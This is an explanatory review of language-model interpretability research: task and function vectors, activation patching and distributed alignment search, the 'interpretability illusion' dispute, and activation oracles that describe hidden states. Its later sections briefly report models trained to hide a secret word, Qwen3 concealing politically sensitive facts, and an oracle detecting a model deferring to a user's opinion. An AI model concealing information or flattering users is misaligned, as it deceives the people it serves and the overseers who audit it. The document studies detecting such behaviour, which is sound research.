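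In the third pair of tasks, the examples were for giving the last item and the vector was for giving the first. The model gave the first item in 78% of cases, but the top row of the table shows that models often do this even without examples, so a patch that only disrupted the "last item" rule might have had a similar effect. The other two results are harder to explain this way, because models almost never capitalised a letter or gave an "-ing" form without examples. Three pairs of simple tasks are still limited evidence for a general claim about in-context learning.

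### A function vector from ten attention heads

A hidden state contains everything the model has stored at that token, not just the rule. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the rule by finding the attention heads that bring it to the final token. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For a task t, run the model on 100 prompts with ten examples each, and average the output of every attention head at the final token. Call the average for head j in layer ℓ āℓj.
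2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the list no longer demonstrates the rule. In a run on this shuffled prompt p̃, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y rises: P(y | p̃, with āℓj inserted) − P(y | p̃).
3. Average this effect over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, a model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, the researchers selected 10 of the 448 heads.
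4. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for task t. The sum is the function vector, vₜ = Σ āℓj.

To test it, they added vₜ to the hidden state h at the final token, about a third of the way through the layers. This keeps the original state, whereas a task vector replaces it. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

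| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These results also date from 2023. The researchers tested only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten proper examples, so accuracy with the full list is 100% by design. Shuffled examples help even without the vector, probably because they still show what kind of word the answer should be.

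The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. However, function vectors had little effect on GPT-J in some tasks, including finding synonyms and judging sentiment.

A function vector might work only by making certain words more likely, such as the names of capital cities. To test this, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 words as the originals. For capitals, accuracy with no examples in the prompt was 83.2% with the original vector and 58.1% with the substitute, so favouring the right words may explain much of the effect. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so the antonym vector must contain more than a preference for those words.

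Neither inserting the function vector nor selecting the heads shows that the model needs the vector in an ordinary run. Step 2 repairs a run whose examples are useless, but a model with good examples might infer the rule just as well without these heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tests this by disabling heads. It compares function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, and concludes that the function-vector heads drive in-context learning.

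That result is evidence that the heads are necessary, but it is weaker evidence that the vector is. Disabling a head removes all of its output, and the function-vector heads also scored fairly high on the measure for induction heads, so some of the damage may come from worse copying. A more specific test would leave the heads working and remove only the direction of vₜ from the final token's hidden state, as in the experiments on sentiment.

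### Label words that gather information

The heads that Todd and colleagues selected attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had already studied such tokens in *Label Words are Anchors*, using classification prompts such as "Review: … Sentiment: Positive", in which "Positive" is the label word. They proposed that label words collect information from their examples in the early layers, and that the final token draws on the label words in the later layers.

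To test the first part, they stopped the label words in GPT2-XL and GPT-J from attending to the text before them. Blocking this attention in the first five layers greatly changed the models' outputs. Blocking it in the last five layers had little effect, as did blocking it for the same number of randomly chosen words instead of the label words.

They also tried replacing the list with a few of its hidden states. They ran the model on the examples once and kept only the states at the label words and at formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The table gives averages over four classification tasks. "Same answer" is the share of queries on which the model gave the same label as it did with the full list.

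| What the model received with the query | GPT-J, same answer | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT2-XL, same answer | GPT2-XL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 100% | 56.8% | 100% | 51.9% |
| States at formatting and label words | 89.1% | 55.6% | 79.5% | 45.0% |
| States at formatting and random other words | 49.0% | 31.5% | 49.0% | 40.0% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 71.1% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 41.7% |
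| Formatting and label words as plain text | 53.5% | 40.8% | 51.1% | 38.8% |

The "same answer" columns compare the model's predictions with its own earlier predictions, a comparison the personality experiment lacked. They are more informative than accuracy here because GPT2-XL was right only 15% of the time on a task with four emotions, below the 25% expected from guessing. The last row shows that the states at the label words contain more information than the words themselves.

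This summary is less compact than a task vector. It keeps states at several tokens in every layer, while the original lists had only two to six examples, one per class. The label words were also not enough by themselves, because without the formatting words the models tended to answer with common words such as "the".

### Inferring an answer and putting it into words

The labels in a list of examples can be arbitrary, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false. A model then has to decide whether the query is true and also match its answer to the right label. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, tested whether models do these two steps in separate layers.

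In one task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers took the final token's hidden state from a run with the labels "true" and "false", where the model answered "true". They inserted it into a run on different sentences with the labels "cat" and "dog", where the model had answered "dog". If the state contains a verdict that doesn't depend on the label, the second run should now produce "cat".

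In Gemma 7B, patching any of layers 18 to 20 had this effect at least 70% of the time with nearly every set of labels. Patches in earlier layers mostly left the answer as "dog", while those in later layers increasingly produced "true". The patch also worked in some middle layers of three other models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B.

The inserted state might have contained only the first pair of sentences, which the second run then evaluated. To check this, Tao and colleagues gave the first run a task that the second run's examples didn't show, such as detecting negation, using the same kind of sentences. The patch still often transferred the answer, but the results varied more, and the researchers treat them as weaker evidence.

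The experiment with "cat" and "dog" also shows that, in these classification tasks, the model still uses the list after it has made the classification. The patch replaces the final token's entire state with one from a run that never mentioned cats, so the word "cat" can reach the answer only if later layers attend to the rest of the prompt. In the two-step account of Hendel and colleagues, by contrast, the later layers need only the query and the task vector.

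### When one vector fails

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples and acts like one representative example. This would explain why task vectors work, and also why they should fail when one example isn't enough to define the task. The study found them weakest on bijection tasks, where each output belongs to exactly one input, so the mapping can also run backwards. For instance, a list might contain both "chat → cat" and "dog → chien", but neither pair alone shows that the model should translate in both directions.

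The same is true of linear regression. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trains models on examples of the rule y = wᵀx, where the model has to infer the weights w. If w contains five numbers, one example gives only one equation with five unknowns, so a single representative example can't determine w, though five suitable ones can. A vector could still work if it stored the five weights directly. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a limitation of the earlier method for extracting the vector restricts its use on regression tasks, and develops another method.

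Some tasks combine two operations, and here several vectors can do better than one. Todd and colleagues asked GPT-J for the capital of the last country in lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They built a vector from three simpler tasks:

v(capital of last) = v(capital of first) + v(copy last) − v(copy first)

This combined vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from the full task and 32% for ten ordinary examples. But when the task was to translate the last word into French, the combined vector scored 6%, the extracted vector 16% and the examples 45%. Adding vectors is therefore not a reliable way to build up complex tasks.

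A prompt can also mix examples of different tasks. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that models can learn several tasks in superposition, meaning at the same time. To get a vector for each task, it uses 100 prompts with 60 examples of that task alone, and chooses the layer separately for each task. Each vector represents one component of a mixed prompt, so it doesn't show that the model would compress the mixed list into a single state.

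### Task vectors and function vectors

Researchers disagree on whether task vectors and function vectors are the same thing. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) treats them as one idea that two groups discovered independently, while *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) calls task vectors an alternative account.

The best evidence that the two kinds of vector contain similar information comes from *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), which found that both work mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer. This also suggests that a model forms a usable summary where an answer is due, rather than carrying one finished summary from token to token through the list. However, the methods are not interchangeable, since the researchers couldn't get function vectors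 to work on Gemma 3 models.

Todd and colleagues also compared function vectors with something close to a task vector, the average of whole hidden states over many prompts. On prompts with no examples, adding this average to GPT-J's hidden state gave 9.5% accuracy, while adding function vectors gave 57.5%. The average may still contain the rule, along with other information that interferes when added to an existing state. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the state.

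Even function vectors for the same task can differ. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted some from written instructions instead of examples. In the best models, these raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%, and adding both kinds together helped. The two kinds relied on partly different attention heads, so a model may have more than one compact representation of a task.

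### A shared rule and separate details

A task vector seems to contain mainly the rule that the examples share. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different lists and dummy queries, and found that vectors for the same task lay close together. The vector therefore depends more on the task than on the choice of examples. The examples may still leave traces in it, since a single vector can hold much more than a rule, as the experiments on cramming text into one vector showed.

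Function vectors are weaker evidence that the model itself discards the details of the examples. Each one is an average over 100 prompts, which cancels out most of what is specific to any one list. The vector's success shows that the rule is enough for these tasks, but the researchers did much of the compression by averaging.

The rule can also be very short if the model already knows the task. Choosing one of 1,024 familiar tasks takes ten bits. A vector for English-to-French translation doesn't need to contain any French, because the vocabulary is in the model's weights. Adding a function vector near the end of the model has almost no effect, so Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure in the layers after it.

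Ten pairs of antonyms repeat the same rule ten times, so losing one pair may not matter, but a contract may state the notice period only once, and the model can't supply that number from its training. Every query after a list of antonyms also needs the same rule, whereas a question after a contract may concern the notice period, the late fee or the governing law. A summary made before the question may therefore omit the detail needed to answer it. Training a model to compress its prompts might preserve more details, but the success of task vectors doesn't show that ordinary models compress documents this way.

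Invented word pairs would be a useful test of how many separate details an ordinary model stores in one hidden state. Suppose a list contains "zorp → river" and "flink → table", and the query is "flink". No general rule gives the answer, so a task vector would work only if it contained that pair. Researchers could repeat the insertion test with two, ten and fifty such pairs.

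## When swapping hidden states gives a misleading result

Swapping hidden states is most informative when the researcher knows what a state should contain and what answer a different value would imply. Arithmetic problems meet both conditions. In one experiment, researchers used them to study a model that reasons in a short series of hidden vectors instead of text. Its training method, CODI, rewards the model for correct answers and for matching its hidden states to those it has when it reasons in words (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*).

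The model was a version of Llama 3.2 1B that produced six vectors before each answer. In a typical problem, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, every member then recruits 2 others, and the model has to find the team's final size. The three steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Decoding the vectors suggested that the third contained the 8 and the fifth contained the 16.

The researchers overwrote one vector at a time with an average from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate values. If the values were different, accuracy fell notably only when the researchers overwrote the third or fifth vector. They also checked how often the model gave the answer that the new value implies. For example, if 20 replaces 16, the team should have 8 + 20 = 28 people. The model gave the implied answer much more often than after a swap with a random vector,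 but still not very often.

One reason may be that the original numbers were still in the prompt. The same model solved 36.7% of GSM8K problems with no reasoning and 41.6% with the vectors, so it often didn't need them. The researchers then erased the specific numbers by averaging the prompt's hidden states over 50 versions of each problem. Accuracy dropped almost to zero. Restoring the six vectors brought it back to about 20%, compared with 55% in ordinary runs. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, but vectors with different values didn't help.

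As these results illustrate, swapping a supposed summary between two inputs should leave the answer unchanged if its value is the same in both. If the values differ, the answer should change to the one the new value implies. Suppose a hidden state from a restaurant review contains both "positive" and "excellent soup". Swapping it into a negative review might change the answer to yes because of the soup rather than the positive sentiment. A swap between two positive reviews, only one of which mentions soup, could reveal this.

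The CODI experiment supports the first side of the rule less strongly than it seems. Averaging over many problems removes most of their other details, so the test didn't show that the details of a single problem would be harmless. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues call activation patching "interchange intervention" and use it to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network.

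For the recruitment problem, the algorithm might be s = a + b, t = s × c, answer = s + t. The researcher assigns s to the third vector and t to the fifth, then makes the same swaps in the algorithm and the network. If the two always give the same answer, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that responds to interventions in the same way. Geiger and colleagues compare this to describing the weather or an economy with a few large-scale variables. A network is easier to study than either, because researchers can measure and set every number in it exactly.

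In practice, the match is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer

This score counts both pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it should stay the same, so it needs a baseline. Suppose half the restaurant reviews are positive and a researcher pairs them at random. In half the pairs, both reviews have the same sentiment, so the answer should stay the same. A swap that does nothing would therefore score 50% if the model's original answers are all correct.

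### Learning which part to swap

A summary may occupy only a small part of a hidden state, and researchers seldom know which part. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the strongest sentiment direction in the study of film reviews, learns it from examples. It rotates the hidden state into new coordinates, swaps the first few of them and rotates the result back. For a single direction v of length 1, the state h becomes

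h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h′ is the state from the other input. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

DAS leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only the rotation R, so as to minimise

L(R) = −Σ log P(y\* | x, swap from x′ using R)

Here y\* is the answer the algorithm gives after the same swap. The method therefore favours any direction that produces y\* when swapped, even if the model doesn't use that direction in ordinary runs.

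### A direction that matters only after a swap

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how swapping hidden states can mislead. A hidden state of two numbers is enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose a component's state is (1, 0) for every positive restaurant review and (−1, 0) for every negative one. The later layers ignore the first number and add four times the second to the model's score for "yes". In ordinary runs the second number is always 0, so this component has no effect on the answer.

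The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 mixes the two numbers equally. For the positive review, v·h′ is 0.71, and for the negative one, v·h is −0.71. The difference is 1.41, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1). Swapping the positive value into the negative review therefore changes its state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

| What the researcher swaps into the negative review | New state | Change in the score for "yes" |
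|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Equal mix of the two | (0, 1) | +4 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

The mixed direction combines a number that is linked to sentiment but doesn't affect the answer with one that can affect the answer but is normally inactive. The reverse swap gives (0, −1) and lowers the score by 4. A swap between two positive reviews doesn't change the score. The direction therefore meets both parts of the rule, even though the model's answers never depend on it in ordinary runs. The last row shows the problem, because swapping the whole state has no effect.

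Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small. The prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. It processes each token separately, and the earlier research had found that it contributes little. The block computes 3,072 numbers and reduces them to 768, so there are at least 2,304 dimensions along which changing the 3,072 numbers doesn't affect its output.

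The researchers swapped states between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model predict the wrong name. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
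| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in that hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feed-forward block behaves like the invented example. It has a sizeable effect by itself, but a much smaller one without the part that later layers can't receive. Swapping the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. The direction in the hidden state passes all three tests. Every part of that state can be read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues treated the part that three of the name-copying heads couldn't read as the ignored part.

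They also replaced the feed-forward block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A block with random weights can't have learned to store the order of the names, so the effect must come mostly from the search for a direction. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward blocks between two components that exchange information.

They advise searching in the hidden state between layers instead. Information can bypass a feed-forward block, but everything a token passes to later layers has to be in its hidden state. They also recommend checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

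### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test for an illusion also counts good directions as illusions.

Their example is a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is x. Suppose a researcher runs the network on input 1 and swaps in part of the state from input 5. Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping the equal mix of the first two gives (3, 2, 1), which also outputs 5. In ordinary runs only the third number carries x to the output, so the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), should pass any reasonable test.

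Part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the intended change from 1 to 5. By the standard of Makelov and colleagues, the good direction would count as an illusion.

This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45, whereas an ordinary swap along a direction uses a length of 1. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. Wu and colleagues point out that the original code does rescale, but they write that rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, which the arithmetic contradicts. However, the misleading mix also passes after rescaling. The network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both candidates' remainders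 point along it, so the network is too simple to show whether the test works.

The broader objection holds without this example. Inputs make hidden states vary along some directions and not others, and there is no reason to expect later layers to use all of that variation. A genuine summary could therefore have a large part that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues regard directions like the one in GPT-2 as facts about how the network represents information, and would be interested in good examples of them.

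They also doubt that the GPT-2 experiment found relevant structure in the feed-forward block, because only 4.2% of answers switched. They note that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 normally made the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce that ratio to about 6, which is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues argue that three such components together would switch the answer.

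Their second experiment is more open to criticism because they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that training on one pair can produce a direction that simply returns the other prompt's answer, and that DAS needs many training examples and a separate test set. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

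The remaining dispute is about what counts as part of a mechanism. When the equal mix in the invented example raises the score for "yes" by 4, the opposite mix, (1, −1)/√2, lowers it by 4, so one could say that the component contains two sentiment summaries that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, partly because it would have to hold for every feed-forward block on the route. Their whole-state swap is the better test of whether an answer depends on a summary. It puts the component into a state that real inputs produce, whereas no review in the example produces (0, 1).

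### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

DAS can find only summaries that lie along straight directions, so it may miss one that a model stores on a curved surface. One remedy is to replace the rotation with an invertible function that can bend the space.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm can match any network if this function has no limits. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two inputs produce the same hidden state, that every possible answer can be reached from some hidden state at each layer, and that the network already solves the task.

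Roughly, a sufficiently flexible function can work like a lookup table. It can identify the review from the hidden state, look up whether the review is positive, and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse function can select a hidden state that makes the network give the required answer. The swap test then succeeds perfectly because the function has summarised the review, even if the network never does.

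This problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible functions on networks with random weights. They reached an IIA above 80% for a small network whose task was to check whether the inputs matched in both of two pairs or differed in both. For language models from the Pythia family, they used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the order of the names. The algorithm matched the models perfectly even before training. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, can't do the task even after training, although the algorithm then matched them less closely.

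Some matches were hard to learn. On the comparison task, the match to an algorithm that stores a copy of the first input stayed at about 50% with every kind of function. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the functions' limited capacity, because the hidden states did seem to contain the input.

One response is to allow only rotations, as DAS does. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, while the IIA of the most flexible function was near 100% from the start. But Sutter and colleagues can't justify this restriction in general, since some information seems to have a curved representation. The IIA of rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even rotations may learn part of the task.

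Another approach is to report how IIA changes as the function becomes more complex. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, and none of the measures they proposed became a universal standard. To check a result about summaries, a researcher could run the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search finds a "summary" there too, the original result is little evidence that the trained model uses one.

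A third safeguard is to test on inputs of a different kind from those used in training. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the flexible function failed. It had done well on unseen sentences when the names could overlap, so holding back some examples isn't enough. Testing a direction learned from restaurant reviews on hotel reviews would be harder and more useful than testing it on unseen restaurant reviews.

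### When other components compensate

A swap or ablation can also miss a real dependence if other parts of the model compensate for the change. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which later parts of a model became active after the researchers disabled an earlier one, an effect called self-repair. GPT-2 has something similar in the task with Mary and John, where backup heads act somewhat like the main heads that copy the name.

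Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit difference between "yes" and "no", and a backup head adds nothing. When a researcher disables the main head, the backup adds 2.4. The logit difference falls by only 0.6, so the main head appears to contribute a fifth of what it does in ordinary runs. If the researcher holds the backup at its usual output while disabling the main head, the logit difference falls by the full 3, which is the head's ordinary contribution. The smaller figure is also useful because it measures how much the logit difference changes when the backup can compensate for losing the main head.

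Several copies of a summary can hide a dependence in the same way, except that copies are already active before anyone changes the model. Ma and Rui found a similar problem in their study of rhyming couplets. Patching any single attention head at the line break in Gemma 3 27B did not measurably change the rhyme, so testing one head at a time would have missed the five heads that together affected it.

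The same uncertainty affects experiments on hidden reasoning. Li and colleagues set one reasoning vector at a time to zero in models trained with CODI or a related method, Coconut. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% of answers or more in several settings, depending on the vector. On CommonsenseQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it mostly changed less than 10%. Stronger base models were less affected.

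Li and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies more on the intermediate vectors. That fits the CODI swap test, but a low figure for one vector doesn't show that the model ignores it. Li and colleagues also found that a vector's influence often skips the next vector and reaches a later one directly, so the model may have other routes to the answer. Setting a vector to zero removes its content without substituting a different value, so the experiment can't test whether the answer changes in a predicted way.

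### Rhymes that are stored but not used

In two large models, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break but could hardly change it there. Compensation could in principle explain this too, but patching the rhyming word worked at every layer in both models. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may attend to this word and pick up information that the model doesn't use later. They got the same pattern when they added a steering vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

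*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) similarly failed to change the rhyme by intervening at the line break, in seven test settings with 444 pairs and 8,640 lines of verse. The interventions almost always changed the next token but had no effect six words later. Unlike Ma and Rui, the study also failed to read a plan from the line break. It offers three possible explanations. Planning may appear only in larger models, since the original evidence came from one that was 100 to 1,000 times bigger. The plan may take a form that the study's tools can't detect. Or the models may choose the rhyme only when they reach it, which the study calls "an inference from absence" rather than a finding.

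Other studies have changed rhymes in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by steering rhyme features at the end of the first line. This needn't conflict with Ma and Rui's results, because the end of the line includes the rhyming word as well as the line break. The study then kept the words the model had written under steering, removed the steering, and let the model finish the line. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words written under steering often didn't suit the new rhyme strongly enough to keep the model on it. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the study included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully without steering.

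*What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering could shift rhymes even in small models, though planning was weaker there, and that the positions involved differed between models. Steering can push a hidden state further than any real couplet would, so it may activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. To test whether a stored rhyme matters in ordinary writing, a researcher could limit the push to the range that real couplets produce and compare its effect with that of swapping the whole state at the same token.

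## Translating hidden states into words

When the input is a long contract or a set of medical notes, researchers may not know what to look for in a hidden state, so they can't plan a swap test. Some pass the hidden state to a second language model and ask it to describe the contents. If the descriptions were reliable, anyone could read a hidden summary as easily as a written one. But the second model knows enough about the world to write a plausible description of almost anything.

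An early method, Patchscopes (2024), copies one hidden state from the target model into a describer, which may be a copy of the target with no further training. This happens while the describer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", which it then continues as if the copied state were its own. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trains the describer on hidden states paired with questions and answers. For example, the describer might receive states from a model instructed to act like a pirate and learn to answer a question about that model's tone.

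### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. To ask one about a film review, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the target on the review and copy its hidden states at one or more tokens, usually from halfway through the layers.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, a placeholder token for each copied state, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
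3. After the oracle's second layer, add each copied state v to the oracle's own state h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the length of h: h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
4. Let the oracle's remaining layers run and write the answer as ordinary text.

If h has length 5 and v is (30, 40), which has length 50, step 3 adds (3, 4). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the copied state but not its length.

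The oracle starts as a copy of the target and trains on about a million examples. In about 60% of them, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the copied ones. The rest are questions about a model's instructions and yes-or-no questions about texts.

In one test, 20 versions of the model Gemma 2 9B had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads hidden states. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had never trained on these versions of the model, so it must have decoded the word from some trace in their hidden states, as a successful probe does.

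### Good answers without any hidden states

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) tests whether the descriptions produced by Patchscopes and LatentQA contain privileged information, meaning information available from a model's hidden states but not from its input or from prompting it.

They began with a test from earlier studies. The target read a text that mentioned, for instance, the United States, and the describer had to name the country's currency. Other questions were about foods, athletes, products and stars. As an input-only baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no hidden states. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

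| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, one hidden state | 38% | 27% |
| LatentQA, all hidden states from one layer | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The LatentQA describer didn't receive the text, so it must have extracted the topic, the United States, from the hidden states. But "dollar" could have come from either the hidden states or the describer's own weights. The baseline shows that this test can't distinguish the two sources, because the target and describer models encode the same facts.

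To check whether a describer could work this way, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text and also averaged 64%, doing worse than the LatentQA describer on athletes and better on foods. The hidden states preserve enough of the text for a describer to recover the subject and supply the answer itself.

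### When the target and the describer know different things

The researchers next trained the target on facts that the describer had not been trained on, using biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. In one version, these details fitted the stereotypes that the person's name suggests. A second version shuffled the details among the people, and a third replaced them with invented ones. The describer then answered questions using the target's hidden states. The table gives averages over the six details for Llama.

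| Details the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, a describer can do fairly well by recovering the name and guessing the details from it. Shuffling the details makes such guesses useless, and LatentQA's accuracy falls almost to zero. Patchscopes does better on the shuffled details, mainly for sports and board games, probably because it gets one attempt per layer and there are few likely answers. Another comparison also suggests that the describer guesses from the name. When it read hidden states from a target that had learned the shuffled details, its answers matched the original, stereotypical details better than the ones the target had learned.

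The facts may not have been in the hidden states, so the zeros in the last row don't prove that describers can never read new facts. A model might retrieve someone's favourite food only when asked about it. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, even a probe trained to find such facts averaged only 25% on new people. Describers that had learned about the same invented world did about as well, at 24% for LatentQA and 35% for Patchscopes.

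Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They taught the invented details to the describer and used the original Llama, which had never encountered them, as the target. A faithful describer should have scored zero, but LatentQA averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since there were so few possible answers, but none can have come from the target. The describers did no worse than when the target knew the facts.

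### Replies and further tests

In response to the early version of this study, Karvonen and colleagues built their own set of 100 invented people with shuffled details. They gave the target model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", then asked the oracle about her. The oracle came from the original model and had never learned the facts. Across three open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained describer and 14% for the full oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the full oracle reached 35%, but an oracle with narrower training did about as well.

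This is better evidence of privileged information, since the oracle couldn't have recalled facts it had never seen. But it could still have learned to guess better. Giving the oracle hidden states from a target that also hadn't learned the facts would show how many correct answers come from guessing.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports less encouraging results with oracles for Qwen3 models. The researchers gave the target model word problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. They then selected 54 neutral phrases that could appear in its reasoning with either version, such as "That means we only need to". The tokens were the same in both conditions, but the hidden states could differ because of the earlier text. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. A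 probe on the same states would show whether they contained that information.

They call the underlying problem text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs nearby text and answers from that text. When they asked the oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, about 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After they excluded cases that another model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

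A description can also mislead by reflecting the habits of the model that wrote it. Qwen3 often conceals facts about topics that are politically sensitive in China. An oracle revealed these facts more readily when it received no hidden states than when it did, so its training had apparently loosened its own censorship. An oracle's habits can also make it reveal less. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built on a model that hides a word rarely recovers that word.

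Karvonen and Nanda later co-wrote *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), which attributes much of the earlier near-chance performance to a tendency to answer "no". On one task, detecting whether a model was deferring to a user's opinion, the original oracle was right 50% of the time but had an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so a general preference for "no" doesn't lower it. But this bias can't explain all the earlier results, because Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.60 on their own version of the task.

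Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles need more than one token. When asked why a model was about to reconsider, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token and 2.10 from the last 50. The same base model scored lower than 2.10 with the full text, which suggests that the oracle got some information from the hidden states.

The improved oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agree. On the secret-word test, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the cases. It also can't detect a wrong answer that the oracle gives consistently.

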